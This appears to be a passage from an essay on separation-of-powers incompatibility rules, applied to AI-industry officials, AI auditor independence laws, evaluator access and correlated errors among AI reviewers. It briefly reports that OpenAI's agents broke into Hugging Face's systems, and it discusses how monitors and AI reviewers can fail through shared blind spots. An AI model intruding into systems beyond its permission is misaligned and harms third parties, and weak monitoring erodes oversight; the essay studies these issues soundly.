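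Williams, like McGonnell in Guernsey, needed a different judge for one case, and recusal would have provided one. An incompatibility rule would not have helped Williams, because Castille had left the first office long before he decided the case.

Recusal works less well when conflicts are frequent. Calabresi and Larsen point out that it can distribute a court's work unfairly and that one absence can change the result of a close case on a court with a fixed membership. Earl Warren had this problem in mind when he first refused to lead the Kennedy inquiry, since nobody could predict what litigation it might produce. If someone holding two offices would have to step aside much of the time, it is better to bar her from holding both.

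In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule attacks the maxim behind this argument, that nobody should judge his own cause. He thinks impartiality has drawbacks and that constitutions are sometimes right to sacrifice it. For example, each house of Congress decides disputes over its own members' elections. An outsider might be more impartial, but could use the power to influence who sits in the legislature.

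Congress also sets its own members' pay. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, which took effect in 1992, addresses this conflict of interest by postponing any change until after the next House election. The delay gives voters a chance to react without handing the decision to another branch.

Enforcing incompatibility rules raises the same problem. In the United States, the House and the Senate usually apply the ban to their own members, and in 2024 France's Conseil d'État left the National Assembly to police the ministers' votes. Vermeule's argument is strong in these cases, because the alternative is letting one branch decide who may sit or vote in another. It is much weaker in a case like Williams's, where the other justices could have decided without Castille.

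### A second judgement

When Congress makes something a crime, the executive still has to decide whether to prosecute anyone. Sunstein considers this an important protection for liberty, because the government can punish someone only if both branches agree. If a senator also ran the prosecutions, there would still be two decisions, but the second would come from someone who had already voted to make the conduct a crime.

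A second decision adds more the more independent it is of the first. Suppose two officials each wrongly approve one case in ten, and the government needs both approvals to act. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly approve the same case one time in a hundred. If one person makes both decisions and never changes her mind, the rate stays at one in ten.

Two different people may still tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If each official is wrong in 10 cases in a hundred and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will be wrong in 5.5 cases in a hundred. The second official then prevents slightly less than half of the first one's mistakes, compared with nine tenths if their mistakes were independent.

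The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. The Federalists controlled Congress and the presidency when it passed, and John Adams's administration used it against newspaper editors who supported the opposition. Different people made and enforced the law, but they had the same opponents. Thomas Jefferson, who became president in 1801, thought the Act unconstitutional and pardoned people convicted under it. Having a separate president helped those people only once the president's views differed from those of the Congress that passed the Act.

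Requiring two approvals also blocks some good decisions. If each official wrongly refuses one in ten of the cases that should go ahead, and their mistakes are unrelated, 19 per cent of those cases will be blocked. Sunstein's example is an executive that is lazy or influenced by private interests and does not enforce laws on clean air or workplace safety. People who need those laws might be better off if enforcement did not require a second decision.

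Waldron doubts that second opinions are the reason for separating powers. He calls them a side benefit at best, because legislators and judges should be answering different questions.

An appeal panel or a reviewer in the same institution can often provide a second opinion as well as a ban on holding two offices can, provided that they are free to disagree. The ban does not guarantee that freedom. Alexander Hamilton warned in *The Federalist* that judges who worked closely with the executive might come to share its political views. Calabresi and Larsen report that in the 1960s Justice Abe Fortas helped President Lyndon Johnson draft bills and the 1966 State of the Union address, and took part in White House meetings about the Vietnam War. An incompatibility rule would have allowed all of this because Fortas held no executive office.

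### A limit on one person's total power

A person who holds several offices may have too much power even if each office is limited. She can use one office to protect or extend another, and each office she takes removes a person whose agreement she would otherwise need. Calabresi and Larsen argue that separate office-holders prevent anyone from monopolising power, and that competition between them is good for policy.

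Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept most of the Republic's institutions, including the Senate and elected consuls. But from 23 BC he combined the powers of a tribune, which let him propose laws and veto the acts of other officials, with command over the provinces that held most of the army. He wrote in his account of his career that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office. Even if that was true, none of them had all of his powers at once. He also had great wealth and had won a civil war, so the offices may have disguised his dominance more than they created it.

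Counting offices is a crude way to measure power. A president has one office and a senator who trains with the Air Force Reserve has two, but the president is far more powerful. Narrower powers and shorter terms may therefore limit one person's power more than an incompatibility rule does. A veto limits a person's power only while someone else holds it, and Augustus held the tribunes' veto himself. Disclosure and recusal hardly reduce the total power a person holds.

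### Responsibility and time

Someone with two demanding jobs will probably neglect at least one of them. Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought the Supreme Court's work needed its members' full attention, and according to Calabresi and Larsen he was furious that Justice Robert Jackson had spent a year at Nuremberg.

A second job can also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. From September 1973 to November 1975, Henry Kissinger was both Secretary of State and national security adviser. The adviser is supposed to give the president a fair account of competing advice from the State Department and other departments, so Kissinger was weighing advice that he was responsible for as Secretary of State. Marco Rubio began holding both posts in May 2025.

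Walter Bagehot's case for cabinet government supports the opposite conclusion. If the same people lead the legislature and run the departments, they cannot blame each other when things go wrong, as presidents and Congress often do. This is a good argument about overall results, because voters can more easily see whom to vote out. But it is easier to see who took a particular decision when different people hold the offices.

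Measures weaker than a ban on holding two offices can provide much of this protection. Officials can record the capacity in which they are acting, and a rule that a job is full-time stops the holder from spending working hours on private work as well as on other public offices. Calabresi and Larsen counted 28 state constitutions that forbid judges to practise law.

### Combined powers inside the executive

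If having separate people in different branches is valuable, having them within a branch might be too. Many American agencies make rules, enforce them and decide cases under them. Several Supreme Court justices, including Neil Gorsuch, have objected to this. Their objection rests on what Herz and Stack call the "anti-accumulation principle", which holds that the Constitution forbids any one official or agency to have more than one of the three kinds of power.

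Herz and Stack argue that the Constitution contains no such rule and leaves most of the executive's internal structure to Congress. Supporters of the principle quote *Federalist No. 47*, where Madison warned that "the accumulation of all powers" in the same hands is tyranny, but he was defending a constitution that deliberately mixed some powers, and he objected only when one branch exercised the whole power of another. Congress, the president and the courts also restrain agencies. When an agency treats someone unfairly, Herz and Stack think the proper complaint is that it denied due process, for example by not holding a fair hearing.

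This is persuasive as an account of American constitutional law, but it does not show that separating people inside an agency is pointless. Congress required such separation in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it in a formal hearing, although it exempts the heads of the agency. The rule helps keep the decision impartial, but it does much less to give staff a motive to resist each other, since they all work for an agency whose leaders can make the final decision.

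### Different people and independent wills

Separating persons ensures only that different people hold the offices. Those people have independent wills if neither can instruct, reward or punish the other, no third party can do so to both, and they are willing to disagree.

Russia had different people in its two highest offices from 2008 to 2012. Vladimir Putin had served the maximum of two consecutive terms as president, so Dmitry Medvedev took over and appointed Putin prime minister. In September 2011 they announced that Putin would run for president again, and Putin said they had agreed on this years earlier. Few observers thought Medvedev had been free to govern against Putin's wishes.

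Older theories of government relied on social class to give each part of government a will of its own. *The Rise and Fall of the Separation of Powers* (Calabresi, Berghausen and Albertson, 2012) describes the mixed regime, in which king, aristocracy and commoners would check one another because each represented a different part of society. The English royalist Charles Dallison wanted different people in each branch as early as 1648, but he still gave the king broad powers. The American revolutionaries rejected hereditary rank, so their constitutions had to create independence through elections, secure tenure and rules about holding office.

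| What might be lost | Are different people enough? |
|---|---|
| Clear responsibility and time to do the job | Usually, since each has one job to do and answer for, unless one secretly directs the other |
| Impartiality towards one's own earlier acts | Usually, unless the reviewer depends on the person whose decision she reviews |
| A second judgement | No, because both may make the same mistakes or follow the same orders |
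| A limit on one person's total power | No, because one person may control several office-holders |
| A motive to resist the other branch | No, because both may put the same party or patron first |
| Freedom from a patron | No, because he can still offer a later post or a job for a relative |

In the first two rows, the trouble comes mainly from one person's limits, such as her hours or her attachment to an old decision, and someone else can take over the work. The other four rows depend on the relationship between the office-holders. An incompatibility rule still helps there, because a person cannot be independent of herself. But the two people also need separate ways to get and keep their jobs, and some willingness to defy a party or patron they share.

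## Rules for the people and companies that run AI systems

In 2025 several people who ran or invested in AI companies took part-time posts in the US government, which regulates those companies and buys their products. The Incompatibility Clause did not stop them, because it applies only to members of Congress. A criminal conflict-of-interest statute did apply, but it usually lets officials keep both positions if they stay out of particular decisions.

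Companies can have conflicting roles too. A firm might advise a developer (a company that trains AI models) on safety and then audit the measures it recommended. It would be reviewing its own work, as Ronald Castille did when he ruled on a death sentence he had sought as a prosecutor. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. The two laws differ considerably in how independent an auditor must be.

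### What the conflict-of-interest law requires

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code (GovInfo, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*) bars officers and employees of the executive branch from taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter in which they have a financial interest. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful offence. The president and vice president are exempt.

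Other people's interests can count as the official's own. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an explanation from the Office of Government Ethics, lists those of her spouse and minor children, any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. An AI executive with no shares in her company would therefore still have a conflict over its government contracts. The rule covers a future job once negotiations begin, but not an official's hope that a company will hire her later.

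The law applies only to a "particular matter". A contract counts, and so does a regulation aimed at a single industry, but a broad policy affecting many different groups does not. An AI executive in government would have to stay out of a decision about which developer gets a military contract. She could probably help write a plan for the whole American economy, even if her company would gain from it.

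The official does not have to withdraw if she first obtains a waiver or if a regulation exempts her interest, according to OGE's *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). To grant an individual waiver, the official responsible for her appointment must find that the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect her work. Advisory committee members can instead get a waiver on the ground that the government's need for their services outweighs the possible conflict.

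Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962, partly to make it easier to recruit outside experts. These employees are expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Section 208 still applies to them, but a separate ban on outside pay for government work does not, so a company can keep paying an executive while she serves.

### Musk, Sacks and the Army Reserve executives

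From January 2025, Elon Musk led Donald Trump's drive to cut federal spending through the Department of Government Efficiency. The White House said he was a special government employee, and later told a court that he was a senior adviser with no formal authority over the department. He continued to run Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI.

In February the White House press secretary said that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest. This left him to spot his own conflicts in a job that covered most of the government, including agencies that regulated his companies or had contracts with them. The White House published no waiver for him while he served. Without one, the law required him to stay out of any particular matter affecting those companies, but outsiders could not easily check whether he did.

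Musk left on 30 May 2025, the 131st day of the administration, though the 130-day limit applies to days worked, not calendar days. In July the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. By then he held no government post, so neither recusal nor an incompatibility rule would have applied to him. The award is weak evidence of favouritism, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer.

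David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also as a special government employee. He stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, and received two waivers. The first, in March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. According to the waiver, he and the firm had sold more than $200 million of related holdings, about $85 million of which was his. The second let him work on AI policy while keeping some of his AI investments.

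The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest, and said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The number of investments does not show how much they were worth, or how much any one policy would have changed their value. But Sacks advised on policy for the whole industry, so almost any major decision in his job would probably have affected some of them.

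On 13 June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, an adviser to the developer Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's head of research

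The executives were to serve about 120 hours a year, advising the Army on technology. Unlike Senator Lindsey Graham, they had no seats in Congress, so the Incompatibility Clause did not cover them. A Reserve officer on active duty solely for training counts as a special government employee, so section 208 does cover the executives during that time. The Army said they would not work on projects involving their employers.

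The Defense Department announced OpenAI's contract three days after the ceremony. The timing shows how often the Army's new advisers might have to step aside. It does not suggest that Weil influenced the contract, since officials must have been negotiating it well before he joined. Palantir, Sankar's company, had even more business with the Army, which in August 2025 combined dozens of their agreements into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

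### The case for letting them keep both roles

Defenders of these appointments argue that the government needs people who understand the technology, and that most such people work for or invest in AI companies. Few would give up a senior position for a post that takes three weeks a year. If the government turned them away, it might have to rely on advice from the same companies' lobbyists, who do not have to follow section 208. The military has also long given direct commissions to doctors and lawyers who keep their civilian jobs.

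The comparison with doctors is only partly convincing, since a surgeon's hospital seldom competes for large Army contracts. An executive can also bring his company's assumptions to the Army without working on any contract. If he persuades officers that they need a certain kind of software, his employer may be well placed to sell it to them later.

The delegates of 1787 argued similarly about whether a strict rule would drive away able people, and they had little evidence either. Some people do leave a company for government, as Michael Kratsios did when he left the AI company Scale AI to become the president's science adviser. But that is a full-time post, so his decision does not show that a chief technology officer would resign to give the Army 120 hours a year.

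The argument from scarce expertise is therefore stronger for the four officers than for Sacks. The Army wanted occasional advice from the officers and could keep them out of decisions about their employers' contracts. Sacks's job was to shape policy for the industry he had invested in, and someone with similar knowledge could have sold their investments and done the job full time.

### How a ban on holding both roles would differ

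Suppose Congress had barred officers, directors and employees of AI companies from holding federal posts with responsibility for AI. Musk would have had to choose between xAI and the White House, if the rule covered posts like his, which concerned spending in general. Nobody would have needed to work out which decisions affected his company. The ban would also have covered the broad policies that section 208 leaves out, and his colleagues in government could not have waived it unless Congress had let them.

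A ban on holding two offices would have less effect on Sacks, because owning shares is not holding an office. He could have left Craft Ventures and kept his investments. Congress would need a different kind of rule to make officials sell their investments. The Incompatibility Clause has the same gap. It bars a senator only from also holding federal office, so it doesn't stop her from owning shares in an AI developer or even running one.

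Recusal disrupts an official's work less when conflicts are rare. A Reserve officer who advises on medical records can easily stay out of decisions about one contract. A White House adviser on AI with interests in the industry must either step aside from much of the job or take part in decisions that affect those interests. Waivers allow him to take part despite the conflict. A narrow ban on holding a senior post in AI policy or procurement alongside a company role would address the worst cases, while occasional advisers could continue to disclose their interests and recuse themselves.

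Neither method would have stopped Musk from returning to his companies and dealing with the government on their behalf. Sixteen months after he left government, he signed an accord on AI safety with Trump at the White House as the head of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Sankar as a Palantir executive who attended but did not sign.

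### Services that an auditor may not sell

Accounting has had an incompatibility rule for firms since 2002. Enron, an American energy company, had collapsed the year before, after hiding its debts. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Those additional fees gave Andersen a reason not to upset its client.

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company it audits. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, actuarial work, internal auditing, management, investment banking and legal services. The regulator the Act created to oversee auditors can add to the list. The company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, must approve most other services in advance.

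The same firm may sell all the listed services to companies it does not audit. Like a legislator offered a ministry, it can comply by giving up one of the two roles. Another section adds a cooling-off period. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

The ban on listed services prevents two problems. An auditor that has kept the books would have to check its own entries, and one that also sells management advice risks losing that income if it criticises the accounts. The evidence on the second problem is mixed. Mark DeFond and colleagues, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. They suggested that auditors also feared lawsuits and damage to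 their reputations. An auditor of AI systems may have less reason to fear either, because the field is young and has few agreed standards for showing that an audit was bad.

Under Section 201, the company also still chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), suggests that this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, chosen at random, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment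 changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

### Independence in the AI audit laws

Article 31 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to check certain "high-risk" AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it is assessing, that company's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use them for its own operations. It also may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement.

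Article 31 of the EU AI Act is stricter than section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in one respect, because a notified body may not develop high-risk systems for anybody, while an American accounting firm can advise one company and audit another. The restrictions last as long as the body's designation, which the national authority can suspend or withdraw. They affect fewer companies than they seem to, because most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own products. Article 31 also does not cover people who evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

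An Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits of the developers of the largest AI models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the United States to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and met the Act's other requirements on managing catastrophic risk.

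The developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", and it may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest or set a minimum, so a single share could disqualify an auditor, but a contract for other services might not. Unlike section 201, the Act does not list forbidden services, and a firm that helped write a developer's safety framework could argue that it had no financial interest in the company. The Act also requires audits to be independent and to follow accepted auditing standards, and the Attorney General could reply that the firm's audit failed both requirements. The Act sets no cooling-off period for the auditor's staff, but the report must disclose their conflicts of interest.

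An independent auditor is not much use without access to the evidence. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but let developers require them to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send that same version to the state, so the auditor may know much more than the officials who enforce the law.

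Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those maximums equal 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. Only developers face these penalties, and the Act sets none for an auditor who hides a conflict of interest.

California regulates the auditors instead. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a law, signed on 9 September 2026, under which anyone auditing an AI system's compliance with state law must register from 2029. It contains four main rules on independence:

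- an auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- it may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client
- a person working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit
- the auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit

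The second rule addresses the same problem as the ban on bookkeeping in section 201, but it covers any kind of work rather than a fixed list. It would stop a firm that wrote a safety framework from auditing that framework. An auditing firm could still sell its client unrelated advice, unless the relationship failed the more general test in the first rule.

Earlier versions of the bill would have banned auditors from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The legislature removed that ban, so auditors can join the developer immediately, although the final law makes the developer's former employees wait before auditing it. Retiring judges of India's Supreme Court are in a similar position, but the incentive to please a future employer may be stronger for AI auditors, because developers need people with the same skills and can usually pay them much more than an audit firm can.

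The state's Government Operations Agency can refer an auditor to the Attorney General or, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, remove it from the register. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the independence requirements, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them. This avoids two sets of rules for the same firm, but the standards an AI auditor has to meet will partly depend on whether it is also an accountant.

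A companion law, SB 813, lets the agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, which must take into account whether an organisation depends on the assessed company for its operations or management. The organisation may accept payment from the company at market rates, but not payment tied to the result. Each year it must report any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider conflicts of interest as one of the grounds.

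Developers do not have to use these organisations, but an early version of the bill gave them a strong reason to. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer with a certified model would have had a presumption in its favour if someone sued over harm the model had caused. The Attorney General would also have written the rules on conflicts of interest. The bill no longer contains either provision, and an audit is now only relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. Dropping the presumption probably makes certifiers' independence easier to protect, since developers have less to gain by finding a lenient one.

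| Rule | Who may not do the checking | For how long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 201 | An accounting firm that sells the company a listed service | While it is the auditor | The audit regulator and the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | A body that develops or markets high-risk AI, or has ties to the provider or its competitors | While it is designated | National authorities |
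| Illinois SB 315 | A firm with a financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | No waiting period | The Attorney General, against the developer |
| California AB 1405 | A firm with a conflicting relationship or reviewing its own work, and recent employees of the client | During the audit, or 12 months for former employees | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board |
| California SB 813 | An organisation under the assessed company's control | No period set | The Government Operations Agency |

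Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors but will not license the auditors, while California will register auditors without requiring these developers to hire one. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do both, with the federal government licensing verification organisations that large developers would have to hire. Developers would still choose among the licensed organisations. Licensing could exclude the least independent firms, but it would not remove auditors' incentive to please the companies that hire them, which the Gujarat experiment tried to change.

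### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

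Each company promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards.

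The third and fourth layers resemble the arrangement in accounting, where the auditor reports to independent directors instead of the managers whose work it checks. This can protect an auditor from a chief executive who dislikes its findings, but the directors also have a duty to the company. Press accounts of the accord mention no test for deciding whether an auditor is independent and no cooling-off period, so a company could meet its commitment with an auditor that California would refuse to register. Hindustan Times reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, but Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that it allows for its measures to become law later, which would give legislators a chance to define independence.

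A recent investigation of OpenAI shows why a ban on financial ties is hard to apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models. The credits paid for work that METR might not have been able to afford, and METR published a detailed account of what the agents had done. But METR still depended on the company it was investigating for an expensive tool.

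California's SB 813 would not clearly forbid a company from giving free credits to its evaluator. It allows the assessed company to pay at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, and free credits are a kind of payment. A common fund that all developers paid into could buy the credits instead, so that no single company could cut off an evaluator. That would still leave the separate problem that METR was using a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

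Two weeks before the accord, developers had made a more specific promise about access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can watch a model's development and ask questions as problems arise, while an annual auditor mostly sees finished documents.

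A developer's promise to give evaluators access to its AI systems does not by itself make the evaluators independent. Someone still has to choose them, pay them and decide what they may publish. If the developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, it has the kind of power over them that Philip Pettit calls domination. A fixed term, a salary from someone else and a right to report serious problems to a regulator without the company's permission would help.

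Even evaluators with that protection might come to favor the company. American bank regulators have placed examiners inside the largest banks for years, and the banks do not choose them or set their salaries. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that they were too deferential to the banks. Regulators can move examiners between banks to reduce this risk, and federal law makes a senior examiner wait a year before taking a job with a bank she has recently supervised. California removed a similar waiting period from AB 1405, but an evaluator who spends months inside a developer will have more chances than an ordinary auditor to impress a future employer.

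## What counts as one office-holder when AI does the work

A ban on holding two offices only works if someone can tell whether both have the same holder. This is usually easy with people, since a senator who joins the cabinet is plainly the same person in both jobs, but it is often hard with AI systems. For example, METR used OpenAI's models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. Whether those models and agents were one holder or several depends on what a rule counts as one holder.

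A public agency might use one AI system to decide benefit claims and another to hear appeals. The two systems could be two sessions of one model, two models from one company, or models from rival companies that follow the same official's instructions. A rule that no office-holder may do both jobs would have to specify which of these arrangements it forbids.

### Six units a rule could count

| Unit | What two roles share if one unit fills both | What is lost |
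|---|---|---|
| Running instance: one session of a model | The record of the first decision and the reasons for it | Impartiality towards one's own earlier acts |
| Weights: the numbers, fixed by training, that determine a model's responses | Nearly all errors and dispositions | A second judgement |
| Model family: models with a common origin, such as the same base model | Many errors, and often a preference for each other's output | A second judgement, and some impartiality |
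| Operator: whoever deploys the system and sets its instructions | Instructions | A motive to resist |
| Developer: the company that trains the model and can change it | Every later change to the models | Freedom from a patron |
| Owner: whoever controls the developer or the operator | A common controller of budgets and senior appointments | A limit on one party's total power |

If each instance of a model counted as a separate office-holder, the rule would forbid almost nothing, because an agency can open a new session in seconds, and that session need not contain any record of the earlier decision. A legislator cannot get around an incompatibility rule this way, because she cannot copy herself. Counting each set of weights as one office-holder is stricter but still easy to avoid, because a little further training produces a set that is technically new and behaves much like the old one.

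A rule that counted a whole model family as one office-holder would cover a retrained copy. But it would need a test of common origin, and developers do not always disclose which model they started from or whose output they trained on.

Operators, developers and owners are people or companies, so the law already has ways to identify them. An operator can tell the appeals system to uphold every refusal unless the claimant supplies new evidence. If the system sometimes fails to comply, the operator can rewrite the instructions or replace it. A developer that hosts both the deciding model and the reviewing model can change both with one update, even if different operators use them. It loses that power over a model whose weights it has published, because an operator can keep running its own copy. An owner may control two legally separate companies, one supplying the deciding system and the other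 the reviewer, and a rule based only on company identity would count them as two office-holders.

### What a shared blind spot costs

In an illustrative example, the agency's first system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and a second system reviews them all. A reviewer that misses 20 per cent of the errors leaves 20 wrong decisions uncorrected. One that tends to make the same mistakes as the first system might miss 60 per cent and leave 60.

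The agency might well prefer the worse reviewer. If neither reviewer overturns a correct decision, the better one agrees with the first system 920 times and the worse one 960 times. An official who does not know the right answers could take the higher level of agreement as a sign that the first system works well.

Adding reviewers helps only if they differ in which errors they miss. Another reviewer that independently missed 20 per cent would cut the 20 remaining errors to 4, but a second copy of the reviewer with the shared blind spots might miss the same 60. Reviewers also have to be competent. One that shares no blind spots but misses 70 per cent of errors leaves more of them than either of the others.

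Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a similar experiment on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 per cent of the 150 errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 56.7 per cent.

The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than the original model. Song also had to exclude one run whose records might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the other records of Claude's reviews.

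### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. On the first, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices.

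Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average partner about 5.5 points more often. A rule that only required the two systems to come from different companies would have removed a small part of the overlap, and it could have missed closely related models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

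Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, around 20 per cent got none. The difference may not all be error, because some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low had much less chance of doing better at another firm.

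More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Given an error rate of about 8 per cent, when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly six times in ten. The reviewer that misses 60 per cent of errors is therefore plausible, even with models from three competing developers.

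The same study estimates how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth as roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier models were worth 1.4 independent votes. Five smaller open-weight models, each run with two prompts to make a panel of ten, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was worth only 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

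These figures measure independence, not accuracy. The majority vote of the three frontier models was correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with only 60 per cent for the ten open-weight judges. Frontier and open-weight models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), so the most independent partner for a strong model was a much weaker one, which might make a poor reviewer.

Research on forecasting gives a more striking figure but weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The measure subtracts the same outcome from each forecast, which raises the correlation. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

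Two models may also fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model that let questions differ in difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

Their method can also make a blind spot that every model shares look like a hard question, because it infers difficulty from how many models fail. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between the models almost vanished, and it came back as they added models from other companies. They could not tell which explanation was right for the first leaderboard.

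Hossain and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, using the open-weight models to measure difficulty. The correlation among frontier models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This suggests that difficulty explains only part of the correlation, though the questions that are hard for weak models may not be hard for strong ones.

When a claimant loses twice because of the same mistake, the cause makes no difference to the claimant, but the agency needs to know it to choose a remedy. A model from another company can correct an error that comes from one developer's training, but cases that every model gets wrong need a human reviewer or better evidence.

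### How models judge their own and related output

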